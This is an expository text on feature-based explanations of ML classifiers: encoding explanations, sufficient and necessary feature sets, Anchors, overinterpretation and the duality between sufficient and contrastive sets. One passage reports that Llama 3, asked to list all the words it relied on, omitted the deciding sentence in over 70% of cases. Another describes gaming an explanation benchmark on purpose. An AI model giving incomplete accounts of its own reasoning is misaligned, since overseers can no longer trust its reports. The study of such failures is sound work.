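Training a model on inputs with missing features makes such inputs resemble its training data, but it can create another problem. Some methods jointly train a selector network, which receives the whole input and chooses which features to keep, and a predictor network, which predicts the class from only those features. The selector can then signal the class to the predictor through its choice of features.

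In the loan example, suppose the selector infers the lender's decision from the full application. It keeps the postcode (D) if the lender approves and nothing if the lender refuses. The predictor soon learns to output "approve" whenever it receives a postcode, whatever the postcode is.

| Lender's decision | Kept set | Predictor's answer | Chance of approval from the kept values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
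| approve | {D} | approve | 0.625 |
| refuse | nothing | refuse | 0.625 |

The predictor is right about all 16 possible applications, so {D} appears to be a sufficient set for every approval. But the lender's rule ignores the postcode, so its value doesn't change the chance of approval. Under that rule, keeping D and setting A, B and C to zero gives a refusal, which shows that {D} is not sufficient.

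Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that real explanation methods encode the class in their choice of features. They trained L2X to explain the classification of handwritten digits using a single pixel per image. Its predictor reached 96.0% accuracy, although no single pixel's value can distinguish ten digits that well. They then tested the same pixels with EVAL-X, a separate predictor that can't learn this code because it is trained on randomly chosen features. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about what guessing would give.

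They also proved that such training rewards this behaviour. If the input determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and the method penalises larger sets, then the best solution keeps at most one feature per input, because the selector only needs a different signal for each class.

The alternative, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections from the start. On the digits, it kept more pixels and scored 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists who compared explanations for 50 chest X-rays also ranked it clearly first. Their preference shows that the selected regions made medical sense, but it doesn't show that the model used them.

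Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) defined the problem exactly in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation is encoding if, for some kept features and values that occur with positive probability, learning that the selector chose those features changes the probability of the class even after we know their values. In the loan example, the probability of approval is 0.625 given the postcode's value, and rises to 1 when we also know that the selector chose to show it.

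Encoding can be much harder to spot when the kept features are relevant. Puli and colleagues use three fair coin flips, a, b and c. When c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9; when c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. A selector keeps a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c. Suppose it shows us a = 1. On its own, this value makes the label 1 with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

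because half the time the label follows b instead. But the selector shows a only when c is 1, so the true probability is 0.9. The extra confidence comes from c, which the explanation hides.

Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. For patients with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. An explanation that shows only the more predictive scan omits the blood test that determined which scan to use.

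Training on random selections doesn't fully prevent this. REAL-X always kept the deciding feature in the simulations of Jethani and colleagues, where it could keep several features. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it hid the deciding feature on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation and on every image in a test with pictures of cats and dogs. EVAL-X's highest possible score always goes to an explanation that doesn't encode, but when a size limit makes that score unattainable, an encoding explanation can score higher than one that doesn't encode. In the coin example, EVAL-X scores the selector that hides c above one that always shows c alone.

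*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes exploiting this deliberately by selecting ten words from each film review according to how strongly they are associated with the label to be signalled. EVAL-X's accuracy on these words was 83.7%, above the level that is supposed to reveal encoding. Puli and colleagues therefore add a penalty for how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond what the features' values reveal. For any given explanation that encodes, a large enough penalty lowers its score below that of every explanation that doesn't, provided the EVAL-X score and the penalty are both estimated accurately.

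They used this score to test explanations written by Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked the model to predict the sentiment and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

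### The reply: it is still what the model does

Hase and colleagues agree that altered inputs cause problems, but they reject the usual explanation, which is that we can't tell whether lost information or an unfamiliar input caused a drop in confidence. They argue that a single trained model's output changed because we replaced some features, and that there are no separate causes to distinguish. Training on such inputs might have led to a different answer, but it would also have produced a different model.

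I think the reply is right about what the model computes, and for some purposes that is all we need.

If a lender's software fills blank fields with zeros, the model's response to those zeros affects real applicants, whatever caused that response. Similarly, a model's response to a partly blocked image matters if dirt can get on the camera lens. A guarantee that covers every allowed value doesn't depend on the training data. An engineer who discovers that ResNet-50 classifies black squares as crossword puzzles has found a real defect.

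The model's answer to an altered input doesn't help someone who wants to know what evidence led to the original prediction. Covering a patch of an image may change the prediction from "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle", but that doesn't show that the patch contained any of the worm, because covering empty background might have had the same effect.

Hase and colleagues also argue that most people take an explanation to show how the model learned to treat features as evidence. An explanation that depends heavily on the random seed doesn't show this, even if it describes the model's behaviour correctly. They borrow the term "socially misaligned" for explanations that convey something other than what readers expect.

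One remedy is to add a copy of each training example with most of its words removed, so that the model also learns from altered inputs. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it also made it harder to find small sets of words that preserve a prediction. The best sets from a random search left an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did, while the best sets for models trained with the remedy lowered confidence by about 15 points. The other datasets showed no large change of this kind.

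A model's answer to an altered input can show how the model behaves without helping us learn about the world. Knowing how a network responds when black squares cover parts of an X-ray doesn't help a doctor looking for signs of pneumonia. Similarly, a few pixels may be enough to keep a classifier confident without being good evidence of what the photograph shows.

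## Sufficient feature sets

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if the prediction stays the same when we keep those features and remove all the others. How much this tells us depends on how we remove them. In a loan model, for example, having a guarantor might be enough for approval when the other fields are set to zero, for most combinations of values in those fields, or for every combination. Explanation methods exist for each of these versions of sufficiency.

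### Three strengths of sufficiency

The simplest version uses a fixed baseline. Carter and colleagues count a set S as sufficient if

f(x_S) ≥ τ

The threshold τ can be higher than the one that separates the classes. With τ = 0.99, for example, a sufficient set preserves the model's confidence as well as its decision.

The probabilistic version draws the removed features at random and allows some failures. If z is an input drawn at random, S is sufficient at level δ if

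P(z gets the same decision as x | z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) introduced this definition for binary features in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. They set each removed feature independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and called the resulting sets δ-relevant. *Unifying Formal Explanations* allows any distribution over the removed values and calls the sets δ-sufficient.

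The strictest version allows no failures. S is a guaranteed sufficient set if

x[S, r] gets the same decision as x, for every allowed r

For the loan applicant with all four features, {C} and {A, B} pass all three tests, so a refused applicant better shows how the tests differ. Suppose someone has low debt but no steady income and no guarantor, so x = (0, 1, 0, 1). The decision to explain is now the lender's refusal.

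| Kept set | Decision with zeros elsewhere | Chance of refusal with fair coins elsewhere | Guaranteed refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | refuse | 0.375 | no |
| {A} | refuse | 0.5 | no |
| {C} | refuse | 0.75 | no |
| {A, C} | refuse | 1 | yes |

The empty set is sufficient when the baseline is all zeros, because the lender refuses a blank application. For refusal to have a probability of at least 0.7, the set must include the lack of a guarantor. For refusal to be certain, it must also include the missing income, because an applicant with a steady income and low debt would be approved even without a guarantor.

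The method of Carter and colleagues returns no set when the baseline itself reaches the threshold because, they argue, it is hard to say which part of an input is responsible for a default decision. That is reasonable for a rare class such as "this review praises the beer's smell", but refused applicants are the people who tend to ask for explanations. With a baseline of ones, the method would return {A, C} for this applicant.

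A guaranteed set also preserves the decision when the other features are replaced with baseline values or random draws, provided those values are allowed. Neither of these weaker tests implies the other. For the refused applicant, {A} preserves the refusal when the other features are set to zero, but in only half of the random draws. For the original applicant, {A} preserves the approval in three quarters of the random draws, but not when the other features are set to zero.

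### Minimal and minimum sets

The set of all features is always sufficient and explains nothing, so we want small sets. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller sufficient set lies inside it, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. In the loan example, {A, C} is not minimal, because {C} is enough. Both {C} and {A, B} are minimal, but only {C} is minimum.

The minimal sufficient sets overlap more in the admissions classifier of Shih and colleagues. For an applicant with all four features, their table of probabilities gives three minimal sets: work experience and grades; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and grades. Only the first is minimum, because it has two features and the others have three. If we report only that set, the applicant doesn't learn that the decision would have been the same with bad grades.

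Shih and colleagues call minimal guaranteed sets prime-implicant explanations, after an older idea in logic. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) represents a classifier as a logical formula. An implicant is a combination of conditions that makes the formula true, and a prime implicant is one that stops being an implicant if any condition is dropped. The loan rule has two prime implicants, "A and B" and "C", while "C and D" is an implicant but not prime. The minimal guaranteed sets for an approved applicant are the prime implicants that the applicant satisfies.

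Shih and colleagues also defined an explanation for positive decisions. It is the smallest set of "yes" features that keeps the decision when all other features are set to "no", which is like using a baseline of zeros. They showed that the two kinds of explanation coincide for monotone classifiers, in which changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns a positive decision into a negative one. The loan rule is monotone, but few image classifiers are monotone in their pixels.

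### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the best-known probabilistic method in *Anchors*. An anchor is a rule that holds for the input and keeps the prediction the same with high probability (0.95 in their experiments) when everything outside the rule varies. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". The model still predicts a positive review for at least 95% of altered sentences that contain both words.

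Ribeiro and colleagues call this probability the anchor's precision. Its coverage is the share of all randomly altered inputs to which the rule applies. Among rules that are precise enough, the method looks for the one with the highest coverage. An anchor can use a range in place of an exact value, which makes it slightly more general than a set of features. For a model trained on LendingClub loans, one anchor for a bad-loan prediction was a credit score of 649 or lower. An anchor for a good-loan prediction was a score between 649 and 699 with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000.

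The replacement values depend on the type of data. For tables, the method fixes the conditions in the rule and takes the other feature values from another row of the dataset, which is marginal removal. For text, it replaces the other words with similar words of the same part of speech, and for images, it covers the rest of the image with a different photograph.

Computing the precision exactly would usually take too many runs of the model, so the method estimates it from samples. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, and draws most of its samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step and extends them. The resulting rule has a statistical guarantee that its precision is above the target, at a chosen level of confidence.

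A sampling-based search can include irrelevant features in an anchor. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of anchors for text, describes a model that ignores the word "indie", but the word still appeared in four anchors. The paper attributes this error to the default search procedure, because an exhaustive search provably never includes a word the model ignores.

Anchors also become long when a prediction is close to the decision boundary. One model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine of his 12 listed features, including his race and country. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else, but it correctly shows that the prediction is fragile, which a shorter explanation could hide.

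Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's output. The 26 participants had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They saw explanations from anchors or LIME and then predicted the output for new cases, answering "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The results below are for models that predict income or reoffending after prison.

| Explanations seen | Income: correct | Income: answered | Reoffending: correct | Reoffending: answered |
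|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% |
| one from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% |
| one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 95.8% | 45.4% |

People with anchors were usually right when they answered, but they answered less often. On the reoffending data, people given a single LIME explanation were just as accurate and answered more than twice as many cases. With two explanations of the income model, people using LIME were slightly more accurate and answered slightly more cases. The clearest benefit of a sufficient set is therefore that people can tell when it doesn't apply. People were also faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income data after one explanation, compared with 28.5 seconds with LIME.

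### When a true value lowers the probability

A guaranteed sufficient set stays sufficient when another of the applicant's features is fixed at its true value, because this only shortens the list of inputs that have to get the same decision. With a probabilistic set, fixing another feature can make the original decision less likely.

Suppose an applicant has a steady income and a guarantor but high debt, so A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The lender approves because of the guarantor. If fair coin flips set every feature, the probability of approval is 10/16, or 5/8. If B is instead fixed at its true value of 0, income can no longer secure approval. Approval then depends only on the guarantor, and its probability falls to 4/8, or 1/2. With δ = 0.6, the empty set is therefore sufficient, but {B} is not.

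Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* using the fraction that defines the probability. The denominator is the number of inputs that agree with the kept features, and the numerator is the number of those that also get the same decision. Fixing a feature shrinks both numbers. Here the denominator halves, from 16 to 8, but the numerator falls by more than half, from 10 to 4, because high debt counts against approval.

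This makes minimal sets harder to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that a method can stop too early if it starts with all the features and removes one at a time for as long as the probability stays at or above δ. Suppose a bank accepts a payment if the billing country and the delivery country match. Each field is "home" for 90% of payments and "abroad" for 10%, independently of the other. One customer's payment has "abroad" in both fields, so the bank accepts it.

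| Kept set | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| both countries | 1 |
| billing country only | 0.1 |
| delivery country only | 0.1 |
| nothing | 0.82 |

With δ = 0.8, the method can't remove either country alone, so it returns both. But the empty set is also sufficient, because two random payment fields match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. To confirm that a set is minimal, we have to check all the smaller sets inside it, not only those with one feature fewer.

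The problem disappears if we average over all inputs instead of explaining one. In the loan example, a randomly chosen applicant gets the same decision as a random replacement with probability (5/8)² + (3/8)², or about 0.53. If the replacement keeps the applicant's value of B, the average rises to about 0.56, because the probability rises more for applicants with low debt than it falls for the others. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that this average never falls when we add a feature, so removing one feature at a time finds a minimal set. But such a set is a global explanation and doesn't explain the decision for a particular applicant.

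Izza and colleagues propose a different solution that still applies to a single prediction. They require that the probability that a random input both matches the fixed features and gets a different decision be at most δ. Fixing more features never raises this probability. For our applicant, it is 6/16 with no features fixed and 4/16 with B fixed.

A serious drawback of this repair is that the number also falls when we fix a feature the model ignores, because fewer inputs then agree with the kept features. In the loan example, fixing the postcode (D) lowers the number from 6/16 to 3/16. With δ = 0.2, the postcode alone is therefore a minimal set for this approval, although it has no influence on the lender's decision. Under the original definition, with independent features, no minimal set can contain the postcode.

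### Finding sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues find their sufficient input subsets with an algorithm that treats the model as a black box and returns several sets that share no features.

1. Start with all the features. Try removing each remaining feature in turn, and permanently remove the one whose removal leaves the highest score. Continue until no features are left, and record the order.
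2. Start again from the empty set. Add the features back in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, and stop as soon as the score reaches τ. The features added so far form one sufficient set.
3. Mask that set for good. If the remaining features still reach τ, repeat the first two steps on them. Otherwise stop.

Here is the first step for the loan application with all four features, using zeros as the baseline, τ = 0.5 and alphabetical tie-breaking.

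| Features left | Score without A | Score without B | Score without C | Score without D | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| B, C, D | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| C, D | – | – | 0 | 1 | D |
| C | – | – | 0 | – | C |

The algorithm removed C last, so the second step adds it back first. C alone gives a score of 1, which makes {C} the first set. With C masked, A, B and D still give a score of 1, so the algorithm continues. It removes D first, because removing A or B would reduce the score to 0, and then removes A and finally B. Adding them back in reverse order gives a score of 0 with B alone and 1 with both A and B. The second set is {A, B}. The algorithm then stops because only the postcode is left and its score is 0. Breaking ties differently can change the order of the two sets but not the sets themselves.

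Working backwards matters because it tests features together. A, B and D each give a score of 0 on their own, so if we had instead built the second set from nothing, always adding the feature that raises the score most, we might well have started with the postcode.

Running the first step to the end also matters. For one handwritten 9, the score fell below the threshold of 0.7 as the method removed pixels, then later rose above it again. Stopping at the first drop would have produced a much larger set than necessary.

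With *p* features, finding *k* sets takes on the order of *p*²*k* runs of the model. Finding the first set takes ten runs for four features and about 20,000 for a 200-word review. Many of these runs can happen in parallel.

Carter and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, removing any single feature from a returned set brings the score below τ. This is weaker than minimality, since removing two features at once might still leave the score at or above τ, as in the payment example. Second, masking all the returned sets together brings the score below τ, unless the sets cover the whole input. Some of the evidence for the decision must therefore lie inside the sets.

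The printed pseudocode doesn't quite do this, because it leaves out the last set it finds. For the loan application, it would return only {C}, and masking C alone doesn't change the approval. The explanation in the text and the second guarantee both require the last set too.

The collection can also miss sufficient sets that overlap with the ones it contains. On the admissions classifier, the algorithm finds the set containing work experience and grades, masks both features, and stops because the other two give a probability of only 0.006. It therefore misses the two minimal sufficient sets with three features. Carter and colleagues call the collection complete, meaning only that the features outside it can't reach the threshold by themselves.

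### Words that are enough for a beer review

The main test of the method used reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Carter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how highly each reviewer rated a beer's aroma, on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for sets of words that kept the prediction at 0.85 or above when they replaced the other words with an average word vector. Most reviews had only one or two such sets.

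For comparison, they ranked the words with three attribution methods and added words from the top of each ranking until the prediction reached 0.85. One method was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

| How the words were ranked | Median share of the review | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1% | 18.3% |
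| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

The algorithm searches directly for short sets under this mask, so it should do best in this comparison. That result is less interesting than how badly the other rankings sometimes did. For at least one review, reaching the threshold with the integrated gradients ranking required almost the entire text. When the other methods were limited to as many words as the algorithm kept, the model's prediction often fell well below the threshold.

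The sets are mostly easy to understand, and include "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "creme brulee brulee". A convolutional network with similar accuracy had many sets that were general praise, such as "delicious" or "very nice", which suggests that it was worse than this network at separating aroma from taste or appearance. A set that was sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other.

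People had marked the sentences about aroma in some of the reviews. Keeping only those sentences often did not preserve the network's prediction. In one review, the prediction fell from 0.93 to 0.63. The network had apparently relied on words that a person would consider irrelevant.

In a second experiment, Carter and colleagues studied 422 networks that predict whether a particular protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already know the short DNA patterns that many of these proteins recognise, which gives a better standard than human opinion. The sufficient sets matched these patterns more closely than the other methods' explanations did, so a sufficient set can recover a real pattern when a model has learned it.

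### Photographs reduced to a few pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient sets in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird. With a threshold of 0.99, the sufficient sets for three convolutional networks contained on average only 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or about two dozen out of 1,024. To a person, these pixels look like random dots.

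An ImageNet photograph resized for the network Inception v3 has about 89,000 pixels, so finding one set with the original algorithm would require running the network around four billion times. A faster version ranks pixels by a gradient and removes 100 at a time. It still checks that the final set reaches the threshold, but the set may be larger than necessary. With a threshold of 0.9, the sets for Inception v3 contained an average of 9.1% of the pixels. For a photograph of a pizza, the pixels in the set were mostly on the plate and the table.

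Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. To measure it, they kept the 5% of pixels that the backward search removed last and masked the rest. A ResNet-18 network classified 94.8% of these masked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the masked images. When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random, the network did no better than guessing.

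Four people tried to classify 100 of the masked images. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People score about 94% on the full photographs. The comparison is a little unfair to them because the search chose pixels to suit a network, and a search designed for people might have kept an outline or an eye.

The masked images are off-distribution, so the network's confidence in them might be meaningless. Carter and colleagues ran several controls. In the most important one, they trained new networks on only the selected pixels. A new ResNet-18 reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. They concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that help classify new photographs.

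I think this control is weaker than it looks, given the results of training one network on pixels selected by another.

| Chose the pixels | Accuracy on full images | Learned from the pixels | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy on the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 92.6% |

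ResNet-20 was more accurate with 5% of the pixels than it normally is with all of them, and ResNet-18 was less accurate when ResNet-20 chose the pixels. Accuracy seems to depend on which network chose the pixels, not on which one learned from them. This is probably because the choice itself reveals the answer, as it did when the selector kept the postcode to signal an approval. The search uses the whole photograph and keeps the pixels that best support the predicted class, so their pattern can reveal that class. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true one so that the correct label wouldn't leak for misclassified images, but this doesn't stop the prediction from leaking.

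Random pixels can't leak anything in this way. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five times the accuracy of guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% with a random tenth of the pixels and 71.4% with a selected tenth, compared with 77.2% for full images. So a small, scattered set of pixels carries a lot of information about a photograph, but the figures of around 95% probably overstate how much.

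The other controls are mixed:

- **Other networks.** A second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first one's reduced images correctly. The sets are largely specific to one trained network.
- **Overconfidence.** Rescaling the networks' confidence to match their accuracy increased the average set from 2.4% to 2.9% of the pixels for ResNet-20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet-18. For VGG16 it rose to 8.3%, but only 23 images still reached the threshold, down from 9,048.
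- **Position of the pixels.** ResNet-20's pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image, but this came from how the algorithm broke ties. With random tie-breaking, they moved towards the centre.

On ImageNet, the sufficient sets clustered near the borders of the photographs, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. However, some of this pattern may come from the search, because the faster algorithm also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original algorithm mostly did not.

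Misclassified images also had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them, which should have made the sets larger. Randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the sets larger. It also raised ResNet-18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by one percentage point. Averaging the outputs of several networks increased both set size and accuracy.

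### A failed explanation or a finding about the model?

When an explanation of the prediction "dog" is two dozen scattered pixels, Carter and colleagues blame the model and its training data rather than the explanation method. They argue that if a network can classify images from meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation should show those pixels, and that a method designed to produce sensible-looking results could convince people that a bad model works as intended. This is a good argument against judging explanations by how reasonable they look. For example, if a cancer classifier relies on the rulers in doctors' photographs, the explanation should highlight the rulers.

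But the argument holds only if the network relied on those pixels when it classified the full photograph, and sufficiency doesn't show that it did. In the loan example, {C} is enough for approval, but so is {A, B}, and neither is *the* basis of the decision. A photograph has far more possible subsets than a loan application, and the algorithm searches for one that keeps the score high, which it could find even if the network normally uses the dog's whole head. The low transfer between two copies of the same network fits this reading, as does the earlier finding that training on incomplete text can make small sufficient sets of words harder to find.

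Whether the two dozen pixels count as sufficient also depends on how strict the definition is. They keep the prediction when every other pixel is set to a uniform average colour, which provides no evidence for any other class. They would be much less likely to keep it if the other pixels came from a photograph of a ship, and a guarantee would require the prediction to stay the same whatever picture filled the rest of the image.

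Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to that test when they explained why Inception v3 labelled a photograph "beagle". They divided the photograph into large regions, kept some of them, and covered the rest with other photographs. The larger features and stricter test produced an anchor made up of recognisable parts of the dog. The anchor also exposed a flaw in the network, which still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when those parts appeared underwater, in the sky, or attached to a human body.

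A meaningless sufficient set proves that the network will predict a class with high confidence from almost no input, which matters if someone might try to cause a misclassification. But the network may still have used the dog when it classified the full image. To find out, we would have to remove the dog, or the two dozen pixels, and see whether the prediction changes.

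## Necessary feature sets and their relation to sufficient ones

Removing a sufficient set can leave a prediction unchanged, as when the applicant loses the guarantor and the loan is still approved. Necessity concerns whether a prediction depends on certain features being present. Researchers define necessity in several ways, and the definitions can give different results for the same input.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

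A set of features is contrastive if changing only those features can change the decision. In symbols, T is contrastive if

x[all features outside T, r] gets a different decision from x, for some allowed r

A feature set is contrastive if at least one combination of new values for its features changes the prediction. For the approved applicant x = (1, 1, 1, 1), the lender refuses when A and C are both set to 0, so {A, C} is contrastive. {B, C} is contrastive for the same reason. Both sets are minimal, because no single change leads to a refusal. {A, B} is not contrastive, because the applicant still has a guarantor (C) and the lender still approves.

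A feature is indispensable if it belongs to every guaranteed sufficient set. This applicant's minimal guaranteed sets, {C} and {A, B}, have no feature in common, so no feature is indispensable to the approval.

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, define necessity through average scores instead. Here v(S) is the average score under random replacement, so v(nothing) is the model's average score without any information about this input. A set S is necessary in their sense if removing it brings the score back to that level, within a tolerance ε:

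|v(all features outside S) − v(nothing)| ≤ ε

We can call such a set necessary on average. With fair coin flips as replacements, the no-information level of the loan rule is 5/8.

| Removed set | Can new values change the decision? | Average score after removal | Distance from 5/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {C} | no | 1 | 3/8 |
| {A, B} | no | 1 | 3/8 |
| {A, C} | yes | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| {B, C} | yes | 3/4 | 1/8 |
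| {A, B, C} | yes | 5/8 | 0 |

Removing {A, C} makes a refusal possible, but the applicant's low debt still raises the chance of approval from 5/8 to 3/4. Only removing A, B and C together brings the score down to 5/8. An applicant worried about losing the approval would want to know about {A, C}, while an auditor listing everything that influenced the score would need all three.

A set that is necessary on average can also include features that counted against the decision. Suppose another applicant has a steady income and a guarantor (C) but high debt. Changing C alone leads to a refusal, so {C} is contrastive. Removing C lowers the average score to 1/2, which doesn't meet the definition because the score must be exactly 5/8. The score reaches 5/8 only if we also remove the income and the high debt, so the necessary set includes the high debt even though it made approval less likely.

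Papers use "necessary" inconsistently. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) uses "necessary reasons" for minimal contrastive sets, while *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses "necessary" for indispensable features. The approved applicant therefore has two necessary reasons but no necessary features.

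### How contrastive and sufficient sets determine each other

The collection of contrastive sets determines the collection of guaranteed sufficient sets, and vice versa. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) states that each minimal guaranteed sufficient set is a minimal set that shares a feature with every contrastive set, and that the same is true with the two kinds of set swapped. Logicians call this a hitting-set duality, because each set "hits" all the sets of the other kind.

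Their one-line proof relies on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis. A direct proof is also short and starts from the fact that T is contrastive exactly when the features outside T are *not* a guaranteed sufficient set. Both conditions mean that some input agrees with x everywhere outside T and gets a different decision. The rest takes three steps.

1. Every guaranteed sufficient set S shares a feature with every contrastive set T. If they had no feature in common, we could change the decision by changing T while leaving all of S in place, so S would not guarantee the decision.
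2. Any set S that shares a feature with every contrastive set is guaranteed sufficient. If it weren't, some input z would agree with x on S and get a different decision. The features on which z differs from x would then form a contrastive set that has nothing in common with S.
3. Any set T that shares a feature with every guaranteed sufficient set is contrastive. If it weren't, the features outside T would be a guaranteed sufficient set, and T has nothing in common with them.

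Steps 1 and 2 show that the guaranteed sufficient sets are exactly the sets that hit every contrastive set. Steps 1 and 3 show the same with the roles reversed. Identical collections have the same minimal members, which proves the theorem. We only need to hit the minimal sets, because every other set contains one of them.

In the loan example, the approved applicant's minimal contrastive sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. A set that hits both must contain either C or both A and B, which gives the minimal guaranteed sets {C} and {A, B}. In the other direction, a set that hits both {C} and {A, B} must contain C and either A or B, which gives the minimal contrastive sets {A, C} and {B, C} again.

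Reiter's theory is relevant because the applicant's values contradict the statement that the lender refuses the applicant. A minimal guaranteed set is a minimal group of values that still produces the contradiction. A minimal contrastive set is a minimal group of values whose withdrawal removes the contradiction.

A complete list of one kind of set is therefore enough to work out the other kind without running the model again. These lists can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the minimal sets of both kinds for models made of many small decision trees. On a German credit dataset, an applicant had on average 59 minimal guaranteed sets, with about 7.5 features each, and 67 minimal contrastive sets, with about 3.6 features each, so a single set of either kind is a very incomplete explanation. On a different lending dataset, the averages were only 1.8 and 2.0 sets per applicant. Contrastive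 sets were smaller on all six datasets, which Ignatiev and colleagues see as a reason to prefer them for human readers.

The duality depends on considering every allowed value and can fail with a fixed baseline. In the earlier example, a bank accepts a payment if the billing and delivery countries match, and a customer has "abroad" in both fields. With "home" as the baseline, removing either country changes the decision, but removing both doesn't, because the fields match again. The empty set is therefore sufficient, although it shares no feature with either contrastive set. If we consider every allowed value, the only guaranteed set contains both countries, so it shares a feature with each contrastive set, as the duality requires.

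The theorem also covers only changes to any other class, not to a chosen one. Suppose a lender can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a human. A refused applicant may want to know which changes would lead to approval, but step 2 of the proof gives only an input that the lender doesn't refuse, and the lender might refer it instead of approving it. Ignatiev and colleagues use the term "targeted explanations" for sets that lead to a chosen class, and note that the theorem doesn't apply to them.

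### From a possible change to a guaranteed one

A contrastive set identifies features that could change the decision, but it doesn't specify their new values or which other features have to stay the same. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes a stronger explanation, which gives new values for some features and holds certain others at their current values. This guarantees a different decision whatever values the remaining features take.

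The refused applicant from the previous section had low debt but no steady income and no guarantor, x = (0, 1, 0, 1). The only minimal guaranteed set for the refusal is {A, C}, so by duality the minimal contrastive sets are {A} and {C}. Changing either feature alone would lead to approval, but adding a guarantor is safer because the approval then holds whatever happens to the other features. If the applicant gains a steady income but has no guarantor, approval still depends on the debt staying low. The stronger explanation would therefore add "keep your debt low" to the advice about income.

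*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* proves that we can find these conditions by explaining the changed input. With a steady income, the applicant becomes (1, 1, 0, 1), and the minimal guaranteed set for that approval is {A, B}. A is the feature that changed, so B must stay fixed. This matters most when people will take months to act on advice, because their other circumstances may change in that time.

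### Features that every sufficient set contains

The duality also gives a simple test for indispensable features. A feature is indispensable exactly when it forms a contrastive set by itself.

If changing feature i alone can change the decision, then {i} is contrastive. Every guaranteed sufficient set must share a feature with {i}, so every such set contains i, which makes i indispensable. Conversely, if i is indispensable, the set of all the other features can't be a guaranteed sufficient set, because it doesn't contain i. Some change to i alone must therefore change the decision.

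Huang and colleagues prove this without listing any sets, by fixing all the other features and checking whether i can change the decision. One of their examples is a classifier that ignores its fourth feature and outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. When all four features are 1, any two of the first three are sufficient, so no feature is indispensable, as in the loan approval.

Removing one yes/no feature at a time, as in the first table of the loan example, is exactly this test, and it correctly showed that the approval has no indispensable feature. But when a feature has more than two possible values, trying only one replacement may not reveal that it is indispensable. For example, the approval might survive replacing the applicant's income with an average income but not with zero.

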